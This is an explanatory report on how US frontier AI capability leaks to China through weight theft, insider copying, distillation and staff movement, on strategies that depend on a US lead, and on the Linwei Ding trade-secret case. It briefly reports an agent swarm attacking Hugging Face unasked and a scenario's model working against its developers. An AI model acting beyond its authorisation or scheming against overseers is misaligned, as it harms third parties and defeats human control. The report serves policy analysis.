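# Leakage of US frontier AI capabilities to China: espionage, distillation and the movement of researchers

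## What can leak from a US AI lab, and by which routes?

A few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of the world's frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba build rival models. The American lead is the number of months the Chinese companies need to match the best American model. Leakage is any movement of capability from the American companies to the Chinese ones that shortens this lead. Examples include a spy copying files, a Chinese company training its model on an American model's answers and, in the broad sense used here, an American company publishing a research paper.

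Estimates of the US lead usually compare released models, because outsiders can test only those. Just Security's policy article *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* gives an average lead of about seven months since 2023. The lead could be longer if measured on internal models, which may be well ahead of the ones companies sell, but nobody outside the companies is in a good position to know.

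### How a company makes a frontier model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly each node in a network affects the next. Training is the search for good weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad but unrefined knowledge.

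Post-training then shapes the base model for use. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers train it further on chosen examples from one field. In reinforcement learning, they reward the outputs they want and penalise the others; for mathematics and code, a program can often check the answers instead of a person. Much recent progress has come from post-training, and from models that write out their step-by-step working, or reasoning trace, before they answer. Those models need more chip time for each answer. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

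Most of that money buys compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run models. Compute matters to leakage because a government can stop chips at a border, which it can't do with knowledge. The United States began restricting chip exports to China in 2022. *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the policy of those years as a blanket presumption of denial, meaning that an exporter needed a licence to send a high-end AI chip to China and was unlikely to get one. The policy aims to preserve the US lead in compute. The Just Security article cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the US share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74 percent and China's at 14 percent.

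Washington has since loosened some chip export controls and tightened others. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, put Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents under case-by-case review, on conditions listed in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Reuters later reported, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*, that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had approval to buy more than 400,000 H200s. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reported that the department's November 2026 interim rule limits renting advanced chips through data centres in third countries and requires licences to export such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

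### What there is to take

The weights are the most obvious thing to steal. In the *Lock Down the Labs* section of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner observed that a finished model is just "a large file on a computer". According to the research organisation RAND (2024), a thief would also need the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which a skilled engineer might infer from the weights, and enough compute to run the model. The thief would avoid the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4. RAND's estimate for running a model of that period was half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process. Running costs matter more now because reasoning models, which spread after that estimate, use many more tokens per answer. Even so, a state that wanted a stolen model for a few hundred of its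 own engineers would need far fewer chips than a company serving millions of customers.

Model weights reveal little about how to build the next model. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an informal post on threat models, argues that they reveal the architecture but not much else about how the developer built the model. His main exception is a model trained on the developer's internal documents, because a thief could question the model about them. He also thinks weights are most useful to steal when the model is unreleased and speeds up AI research. Nobody needs to steal the weights of an open-weight model, because its developer publishes them for anyone to download and cannot recall them afterwards.

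Algorithmic insight is knowledge of how to train or run a model better, whether it sits in documents and code or only in researchers' heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to its work on model weights, gives as examples new architectures, ways of cleaning training data, post-training methods and tricks that make a finished model cheaper to run. Some insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, while others fit into a few sentences. Participants in a workshop held for the report thought that an overheard phone call could give away even some of the most important ones.

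An insight is valuable because it can replace some of the compute needed to train a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023 in which the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That rate reflects everything the field discovered in those years, so a single stolen insight would account for some fraction of it. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had obtained the method before its inventors published it could have improved every model they trained from then on, but would still have needed the chips, data and engineers to train one. An insight's value may also be short-lived, since someone else may find the same thing within weeks.

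Knowledge of chips and computing infrastructure is a separate asset, though it overlaps with algorithmic insight. It covers the design of the chips, the network that connects them and the software that keeps many thousands of them working on one training run. The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, concerned this kind of material. Such documents explain how to build and operate the systems that train models, but they don't contain a model, and to use them the recipient must buy suitable chips or find a factory that can make them. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser quoted in the Just Security article, thinks China's difficulty in producing advanced chips at scale is the main thing that keeps it from overtaking the United States in AI. If he is right, a stolen chip design is less useful in China than it would be in a country with the best chip factories.

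Capabilities can also leak through a model's outputs, the answers it gives to users. A company sells these, so it cannot keep them secret. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation, and it can be cheap. *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones, though this leaves out the cost of training the base model they started from. Outputs carry only part of what the teacher can do, and providers usually hide or summarise the reasoning traces, which are the most useful part to learn from. Distillation also needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself push a student past the state of the art.

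### Three channels

Insiders or hackers can steal any of these assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of getting at algorithmic insights, from bribery and planted job candidates to wiretaps and unpatched software. They asked security and AI experts which of these were feasible for attackers of different strength. Several were rated feasible even for the weakest class, roughly one person with limited professional skill, a few days and $1,000. These depend on a mistake by the defender, such as an exposed password, a badly configured system or an employee whom a stranger can talk into helping. The ratings are the judgement of about twenty people, so they indicate where a lab is exposed but not how often attackers have exploited it. RAND considers weights easier to guard than ideas, partly because a frontier model fills terabytes and copying that much data is easier to notice. An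 engineer can leave a lab remembering an architecture.

Distillation needs no break-in, because the student model's developer sends requests to the teacher model as a customer would. Some American providers, however, do not accept Chinese companies as customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers no commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that Chinese labs got around this through resellers and fraudulent accounts. Unlike theft, distillation works only on models that a company lets outsiders use, not on those it keeps inside the lab.

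People are the remaining route. Brundage mentions in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that staff move between companies all the time and bring secrets with them. A researcher who leaves a San Francisco lab for one in Beijing may take no files and still know which experiments worked, which failed and what the lab planned to try next. The new employer gains this knowledge along with a skilled worker, but must supply everything else itself.

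The table sets each asset against the channel that usually carries it.

| What leaks | Usual channel | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Theft by an insider or hacker | Chips to run the model, and its architecture if the file does not reveal it. The model then works at once. |
| Algorithmic insight in code or documents | Theft by an insider or hacker | Compute, data and engineers to train a model with it |
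| Algorithmic insight in a researcher's head | A change of employer or country, or a conversation | Compute, data and engineers, and code that the recipient must write afresh |
| Knowledge of chips and infrastructure | Theft by an insider or hacker, or a change of employer | Chips or a factory able to make them, and a model, since the documents contain none |
| Model outputs | Distillation | A base model, compute to train it and continued access to the teacher. Whatever the outputs do not show stays behind. |

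Every row involves compute in some form, which is why people who worry about leakage also tend to care about chip controls. Anthropic argues that distillation lets Chinese labs close the gap that the controls are meant to preserve, and that observers then wrongly conclude that the controls have failed. It adds that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips, so the controls still slow it down. Anthropic supports the controls and competes with the labs it accuses, and its post includes no measurement of how much any of them gained. The Just Security article, which favours sanctions on the same labs, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure the gain from a given campaign.

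### Crime, breach of contract and lawful diffusion

Some of these transfers are serious crimes under US law. Trade-secret theft is the taking of confidential business information for someone else's economic benefit. It becomes economic espionage, a more serious offence, when the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body or agent acting for one. Copying weights or internal design documents for a new employer is trade-secret theft, and it is also economic espionage if prosecutors can prove that intent or knowledge. Hacking into a lab's computers is a separate crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

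AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distilling a competitor's model against that competitor's terms of service is a breach of contract, which gives the provider grounds to close the account or sue. Whether it is also a crime is unsettled. The Just Security article calls it a novel question whether outputs that a company has sold can be its trade secrets, and suggests that a charge of unauthorised access might fit better where the customer used false credentials to get past a block. It adds that an indictment of somebody in China would be hard to enforce on either theory. In May 2025 Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, urged Congress to create a new offence for intentional distillation that violates terms of service.

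Changing jobs is lawful in itself, but a researcher may breach her contract if she discloses something covered by a confidentiality agreement, and may commit a crime if she takes files. What she has learned includes both general skills, which she may use anywhere, and her former employer's secrets, and it is often difficult to tell the two apart.

Much of what has reached China was never secret. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models, in an open paper in 2017, and Chinese developers build on it. American companies have also released open-weight models that anyone in China can download, study and adapt. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, an article against loosening AI rules for the sake of speed, Abiri (2025) argues that capabilities in such a technology spread so quickly that a lead lasts months at most. His evidence is the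 shrinking gap in measured performance between American and Chinese models, but the gap would shrink in the same way whether Chinese labs had read the papers, stolen the files or done the work themselves.

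## Which AI strategies depend on the United States keeping a lead?

Several influential plans for the arrival of very powerful AI assume that the United States will be ahead of China at that point. Some would use the lead to win a political settlement, and others to gain time for safety work. How long the lead must last and how much leakage a plan could tolerate both depend on how the lead would be used.

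### Winning first and sharing afterwards

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed the entente strategy in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He saw no strong reason to expect that AI would favour democracy by itself, so he wanted democracies to hold the upper hand when powerful AI appeared. By powerful AI he meant something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he described this as a new country of 10 million people, each good enough to win a Nobel Prize in any field. Such a country could speed up science and the economy, analyse intelligence and control swarms of drones.

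In Amodei's 2024 essay, a coalition of democracies gets ahead by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It then uses AI to achieve military superiority (the stick) and offers a share in the benefits of AI to every country that supports it (the carrot). Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s programme under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accept, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until taking the same bargain serves them better than continuing to compete. Tegmark, a physicist who thinks the strategy is fundamentally flawed, notes that RAND uses the same name for it.

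Amodei wrote that the advantage could be temporary but would have to last until the coalition had military superiority and its adversaries had recognised this. He did not say how many months that would take. He wanted to deny adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment, and in that passage he did not mention spies in the labs.

Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) expands on how a temporary lead might become a lasting one. DeepSeek had just released models that came close to American ones in some respects at lower cost. Amodei thought the chip controls now mattered more, though many commentators had concluded from the release that they had failed. He told ChinaTalk that the cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek's model, which roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, fit that trend. At that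 rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $25 million a year later. A follower can therefore reach last year's level cheaply, while the leading companies spend the savings on larger models.

Amodei was mainly concerned with AI that surpasses almost all humans at almost everything, which he expected to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. Since AI systems can help to build better AI systems, this temporary lead might then keep growing. Amodei offered this only as a possibility, yet the entente strategy depends heavily on it, because nothing else in the plan turns a few months' advantage into a settlement that adversaries would accept for good. The lead is also vulnerable to theft, because a model that speeds up its owner's research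 would do the same for a rival who stole it.

### Two years or two months

Aschenbrenner had made that theft central to *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, four months before Amodei's essay. He forecast that AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by about 2027. Companies could then run vast numbers of automated researchers and might fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, which he calls an intelligence explosion. He argued that a government that saw this coming would make the labs a top target for its intelligence services. He thought the labs had roughly the security of an ordinary start-up, so he expected China to get what it wanted unless they improved their security.

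Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted to protect both model weights and algorithmic insights, on different timetables. He argued that stolen weights would do the most damage once a model could automate AI research, because China could then start its own intelligence explosion at once, even from far behind, and erase the American lead. Defences against a state take years to build, so he argued that the labs had to begin long before such a model existed.

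Aschenbrenner thought algorithmic insights needed protection immediately. The labs were then working out how to keep improving models as they ran short of internet text to train on, and he thought the answers could help as much as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He predicted that without much better secrecy the key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, or by mid-2026. He proposed measures including data centres cut off from the internet, strict vetting of staff, secure rooms for sensitive research and help from the US intelligence agencies, because he doubted that a private company could hold off a determined state by itself.

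Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead of about two years, rather than two months. He argues that with two months, it would have to race through the intelligence explosion for fear of China's, with no chance to stop if something went wrong. With two years, it could "cash in" part of the lead, for example by giving several months to alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in return for joining an arrangement to limit dangerous uses. That ending resembles the entente strategy. However, two years is a round number, and Aschenbrenner does not show that the safety work could be done in that time.

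Aschenbrenner and Amodei also disagree about what keeps China behind. Aschenbrenner pointed out that China can already make fairly advanced chips and builds power stations much faster than the United States does. He thought China might match American compute later in the decade, in which case the American lead would depend mostly on secrecy, where Amodei relied on chip controls.

### How a theft might change the race

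*AI 2027* (April 2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors, describes a theft month by month. It uses invented companies, with OpenBrain as the leading American lab and DeepCent as its main Chinese rival. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute. Chinese spies steal algorithmic secrets continually, but they expect to steal a set of weights only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. China's leaders must decide whether to take the current model or wait for a better one and risk being unable to steal it.

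In the scenario *AI 2027*, Chinese spies wait until early 2027 to steal Agent-2, a model that roughly triples the speed of algorithmic progress at OpenBrain, a fictional US company. OpenBrain detects the theft too late to stop it. The US government adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company. The attacks achieve little because China has moved much of its compute to a guarded, isolated site. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan.

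OpenBrain stays ahead after the theft because DeepCent has fewer chips to run Agent-2 on and OpenBrain goes on to build Agent-2's successors. But by the autumn DeepCent is only about two months behind. OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to stop using it. A main argument for continuing is that China is so close behind. In one ending the committee continues, and AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other it slows down, the government gives OpenBrain the compute of its American competitors to preserve the lead, and the researchers go back to an older model and build a safer successor.

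Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose the dates and percentages in their scenario themselves, so it can't be used to estimate the probability of a theft. They add a point about timing to Aschenbrenner's argument. A thief who gets only one attempt has a reason to wait for the model that speeds up research most, so the theft would come in the months when the leader most needs to be able to stop development.

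### Spending the lead

By September 2026, Amodei wanted the American companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for this because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time for alignment.

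Amodei argues in the same essay that companies in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party, according to Bauschard's summary in *The Race to What?* (2026). If they slowed further, Amodei fears, the Chinese projects would pull ahead and skip the safety work, and even if nothing went wrong, those projects could dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop, but finds this danger "more asserted than demonstrated".

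Amodei wants the US lead to be "as large as possible" (quoted in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*) because it now limits how much time there is for safety. He proposes much more than the chip measures of 2024. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that he would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop smuggling and the remote use of data centres, and strengthen security to prevent the theft of model weights. NDTV reports that he would also act against unauthorised distillation. Amodei believes these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

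In a policy paper about the state of the competition in 2028, Anthropic estimated that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stop both the evasion of export controls and distillation. It based this estimate on the US advantage in hardware. According to The Decoder, the paper cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, reaches 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The plan also depends on stopping distillation because the chip advantage alone has not kept Chinese models from following closely behind.

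Amodei's slowdown seems to leave little or no margin within the lead he thinks the United States has today. In a second essay on 30 November 2026, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. He called that very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's delay doesn't by itself shorten the national lead, because Google and OpenAI can carry on. A lead of six to 12 months covers an extra year at best, not two. Any further time would have to come from widening the lead or from an agreement with China, and Amodei expects a broad agreement on pace to be hard to reach because each side would have so much to gain by cheating.

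Lifland (2026), one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on *AI 2027*, thinks the shortfall is much larger. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead is "nowhere near that long". He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard for an international deal. Only if that failed would he have the United States resume, as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to hold China back. So his fallback also needs a US lead, though his first choice doesn't.

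The Trump administration draws nearly the opposite lesson from a similar estimate. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly the president's adviser on AI, saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead" and that every month counts. Sacks sees a short lead as a reason to hurry, whereas Amodei thinks the country should use the little time it provides to work on safety. The administration treats staying ahead as the aim, so it has no particular task to finish during the lead and no length of lead that would be enough.

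| Plan or scenario | How long a lead it needs | What the lead is for | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entente strategy (Amodei, 2024 and 2025) | No figure; long enough to gain military superiority and persuade rivals to settle | Bargaining power, then sharing the benefits | Chips |
| Lab-security argument (Aschenbrenner, 2024) | About two years | Safety work during the intelligence explosion, then a deal with China | Mainly secrecy |
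| *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and co-authors, 2025) | No figure; two months makes stopping very hard | Time to withdraw a dangerous model and build a safer one | Both |
| Pacing the frontier (Amodei, 2026) | As long as the slowdown, ideally a year or two | Alignment work and outside evaluation | Both, plus curbs on distillation |

### The four premises of a secured lead

All of these proposals need more than a lead on the day someone measures it. They need a secured lead, one that lasts as long as the plan requires because neither leakage nor the rival's own progress removes it sooner. That comes down to four premises:

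1. A lead exists.
2. It is longer than the task it must cover.
3. Leakage does not consume it before the task is done.
4. The rival cannot close it by its own work in that time.

Whether the United States leads China in AI depends on what one compares. Bauschard points out that the United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China uses AI in more factories. Aschenbrenner's plan needs a lead in AI that can do AI research, and the entente strategy also needs a lead in military uses. A gap between two released models' scores is indirect evidence about either kind of lead.

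The second premise compares two lengths of time, and it is strict because the extra time a leader gains by slowing down cannot exceed its lead, however it spreads out the slowdown. If the leader is L months ahead, both sides have been moving at the same speed, and the leader slows to a fraction s of that speed, the rival catches up after L/(1 − s) months. With a seven-month lead and a leader at half speed, that takes 14 months, in which the leader does seven months' worth of work and so gains seven extra months. If the leader stopped completely, the rival would catch up in seven months, and the gain would be the same.

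This assumes that the rival keeps its speed when the leader slows down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* challenges that assumption, arguing that Chinese labs learn from American models and methods and would also slow down if American labs had less to offer them. If so, a given lead provides more time than the formula suggests. But the formula still needs a task of known length. Aschenbrenner and Amodei give rough figures for their tasks, but the entente strategy has none, so nobody can say in advance how many months of lead it would need.

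Leakage can shrink a lead suddenly or gradually. Theft of the newest weights would cut it to roughly the time the thief needs to get the model running and put it to use, so Aschenbrenner's two-year lead could disappear soon after a theft. Distillation is slower, and a company remains exposed to it for as long as it sells access to its models. Slow leakage would keep the lead from growing however much the leader spends. A defence against one may do nothing about the other. An air-gapped data centre protects weights but does not prevent distillation of a model on public sale, and blocking suspicious customers does not stop a spy on the staff.

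Even a lab that leaked nothing could lose its lead to a rival that worked faster. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) listed energy, talent and compute as the resources that decide who leads, and said that China meaningfully lags only on compute. Secrecy can't help with any of the three. The falling cost of training also helps the follower, since part of the fall comes from published research and better chips. Kumari mentions analysts who credit Chinese labs with their own methods for reducing the computation models need. Chip controls are the main measure in these plans that bears directly on the fourth premise, so the disagreement between Amodei and Aschenbrenner has practical consequences. If China can build enough of its own chips within the period a plan covers, perfect secrecy would delay its catching up but not prevent it.

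## What did the Linwei Ding prosecution establish?

Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* predicted thefts from American AI labs. The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, concerns a theft that took place, and the contested trial left an unusually full public record. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage for China. In August the judge upheld the theft convictions but overturned the espionage convictions, and both Ding and the Justice Department have appealed. As things stand, a court has found that Ding copied confidential documents about Google's AI supercomputers for his own benefit and that of a Chinese start-up, but not that he did so for the Chinese government. The public record does not connect the documents to any Chinese AI model.

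### What Ding did

Ding, a Chinese national, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and worked for several Silicon Valley companies before Google hired him in 2019, Mint reported. Most of the chronology comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the fuller of two sets of charges against him. He worked on software that made graphics chips run efficiently in the data centres where Google trains its models, and his job gave him access to confidential information about how they work.

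Ding began copying on 21 May 2022. Google monitored and logged certain transfers of data out of its network. Ding got around this by pasting the contents of internal documents into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those to a personal Google Cloud account. A Google security manager testified that the pasting removed information identifying the material as Google's, according to the case summaries in Law360's *USA v. Ding*. The uploads continued until 2 May 2023.

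About three weeks after the first upload, the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology emailed Ding about a job. Rongshu, an early-stage company, planned to develop software to speed up machine learning on graphics chips. It offered to make him chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month (then about $14,800), with a bonus and shares. He was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and joined meetings there to raise money for Rongshu.

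By the end of May 2023 Ding was running his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to build a cluster management system, the software that divides work among thousands of chips. He did not tell Google about either company. That month he also applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that funds and trains start-ups, and in November he agreed to give one of its affiliates seven percent of Zhisuan for capital. On 24 November he pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. In a document he circulated a few days later, the company claimed experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

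In December 2023 Ding prepared an application to a Shanghai talent programme, one of the state schemes that offer money and laboratories to people who bring research to China from abroad. He wrote that his product would help bring China's computing infrastructure "on par with the international level".

### How Google found out

Google noticed Ding on or within days of 2 December 2023 because he uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted them as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave Google. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and destroyed everything he had from Google. He did not mention the files from the previous year or his two companies. The same day, a colleague in California scanned Ding's badge at the door of his office building to make it look as if Ding was at work.

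Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. He resigned later that month, after downloading the stolen files from the cloud account to his own computer. On 29 December Google learned of the Beijing pitch, locked his laptop and searched his network history, where it found the uploads of 2022 and 2023. Its investigators also saw the badge scans in the door footage, and the colleague admitted making them on three days at Ding's request. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) identified the colleague as a former intern of Ding's. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

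Google therefore had a record of the uploads all along, and its staff found them once they looked. But it had no alarm that would have prompted them to look, and 19 months passed between the first upload and the discovery. The superseding indictment describes one alarm that might have helped, which alerts the security team when an employee's account logs in from one place while his badge opens a door in another. The badge scans could have set it off if Ding was logged in from China on those days, but prosecutors mention no such alert.

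When Google detected a suspicious upload, its first response ended when Ding signed a false statement. He was later exposed because he publicized his abilities, as a start-up founder has to do to attract investors. An engineer who took the same files to an established Chinese company would not have needed that publicity, and Google would have had less reason to check his history. One case can't show how many such engineers there have been, but it does show that in 2022 an employee could take a great many internal documents out of a leading AI company without special skills or equipment.

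### What the files contained

All seven categories of trade secret in the superseding indictment concern hardware and software for training and running models. Google designs its own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and buys graphics processing units (GPUs) from another company. Three of the categories covered the TPU: the chip's instruction sets and internal specifications, the design of the machines and larger systems built from it, and the software that manages them. Two covered Google's GPU machines and the software that lets GPUs work together. The last two covered the SmartNIC, a network card that Google designed to move data between machines with little delay, and its software. The U.S. Department of Justice's earlier *Indictment* (2024) also listed design specifications for Google's cluster management system.

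None of these categories contains model weights. The GPU and cluster designs would probably have been more useful to a Chinese company than the TPU designs, because the company could apply them to GPUs it had already bought. Some of the value was purely commercial. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), Google meant some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and to reduce its reliance on Nvidia.

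Reports give widely different figures for the size of the theft, mostly because they count different things. The 2024 indictment alleged that Ding took more than 500 confidential files, and the 2025 one alleged more than 1,000. Both cover the same account and the same twelve months, so the increase reflects a revised count rather than further theft. By the trial, prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, totaling an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors alleged that 105 of these documents contained trade secrets.

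After the verdict, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* put the theft at more than 2,000 pages of confidential information containing trade secrets. This is probably the combined length of the 105 documents, which would average about 20 pages each, compared with 11 for the whole collection. A few reports confuse pages with documents. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), for example, reports 105 pages of trade secrets, while Bloomberg Government reports 105 documents.

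### Theft and espionage under US law

Prosecutors charged Ding with one count of trade-secret theft and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories, 14 counts in all. Both charges required proof that he knowingly took a trade secret. For theft, under section 1832 of the federal criminal code, prosecutors also had to show that he intended someone other than Google to profit and knew that this would injure Google. For espionage, under section 1831, they had to show instead that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body or agent acting for it. Each theft count carries a maximum sentence of 10 years, and each espionage count 15.

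Under US law, a person can commit economic espionage without working for a foreign government or passing secrets to one. In 2025 Ding asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss the espionage charges because no government had sponsored the theft and he had disclosed nothing to one. Chhabria refused, as Courthouse News reported in *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). He ruled that prosecutors need to show only that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and that the benefit can be reputational, strategic or tactical as well as economic.

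Chhabria let the charges go to trial largely because of an internal memo indicating that Zhisuan was marketing itself to public universities and city governments. He was more doubtful about the prosecutors' broader theories, that Ding knew of China's AI policies and wanted to advance them, since a person can cite national policy to impress investors while working for himself. Chhabria added that a benefit to China as a country would not be enough unless its government also benefited. At a hearing two months earlier, he had said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360.

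### What the two sides told the jury

The prosecution portrayed Ding as a man whose ambitions exceeded his abilities. He had told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's AI supercomputers. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that prosecutors matched his uploads to his business dealings and argued that he copied more documents when potential investors wanted more technical detail. Prosecution experts testified that the material would let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that had taken Google more than ten years. An FBI agent told the jury that Ding had used a fake email account to impersonate a Google vice president whom he had named as a reference.

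Ding's lawyers mainly disputed that the documents were trade secrets. Information is a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it and it is valuable because others don't have it. The defence pointed out that over 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the 105 documents, and that some carried no confidentiality notice. This is hard to reconcile with the superseding indictment, in which prosecutors wrote that Google gave access only to staff whose jobs involved the subject.

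Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports the defence's argument that Google had already made much of the technology public in its patents. Ding's lawyer Lora Krsulich compared each document to one piece of a puzzle, worth little without the billions of dollars Google had spent on the rest. A defence expert testified that nobody could replicate Google's technology from the documents.

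Her colleague Grant Fondo argued that the government was asking the jury to guess at Ding's intent. According to Fondo, Ding had not used the documents, transferred them to anyone or tried to sell them. The jury deliberated for about three hours and convicted Ding on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026. It evidently accepted that the documents were trade secrets, but it did not have to decide which experts were right about how much work the documents would save a competitor.

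### Why the judge overturned the espionage convictions

Chhabria upheld the theft verdicts. In an order of 29 June, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), he found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the secrets. He had also rejected a defence claim that prosecutors improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury.

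Chhabria's difficulty with the espionage counts was the timing of the evidence. Every count in the superseding indictment covers uploads made between June 2022 and 17 April 2023, but the evidence that Ding was interested in the Chinese government came from the autumn and winter of 2023: the slides citing state policy, the talent programme application and the memo about selling to public bodies. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer from this later evidence what Ding had intended in the spring.

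Casey Boome, a prosecutor, replied that a reasonable jury could find that Ding was already planning to work with Chinese state bodies in May 2022. Prosecutors also argued that his download to his own computer in December 2023, by which time those plans were clear, was part of the same crime as the uploads. Chhabria answered that the theft was complete by April and that prosecutors had never told the jury the download was also a theft. Fondo said prosecutors could have solved the problem at trial "with a few sentences". If he was right, different arguments at trial might have saved the convictions.

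On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. In the order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that there was no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in it. By late 2023 Ding had only developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". In 2025, however, Chhabria had accepted that an intention to serve government customers could support the charge, so the dates may have mattered more to the result than the commercial motive. He called the case "the rare criminal trial" in which a jury convicted without sufficient evidence on one element (Miller, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, 2026).

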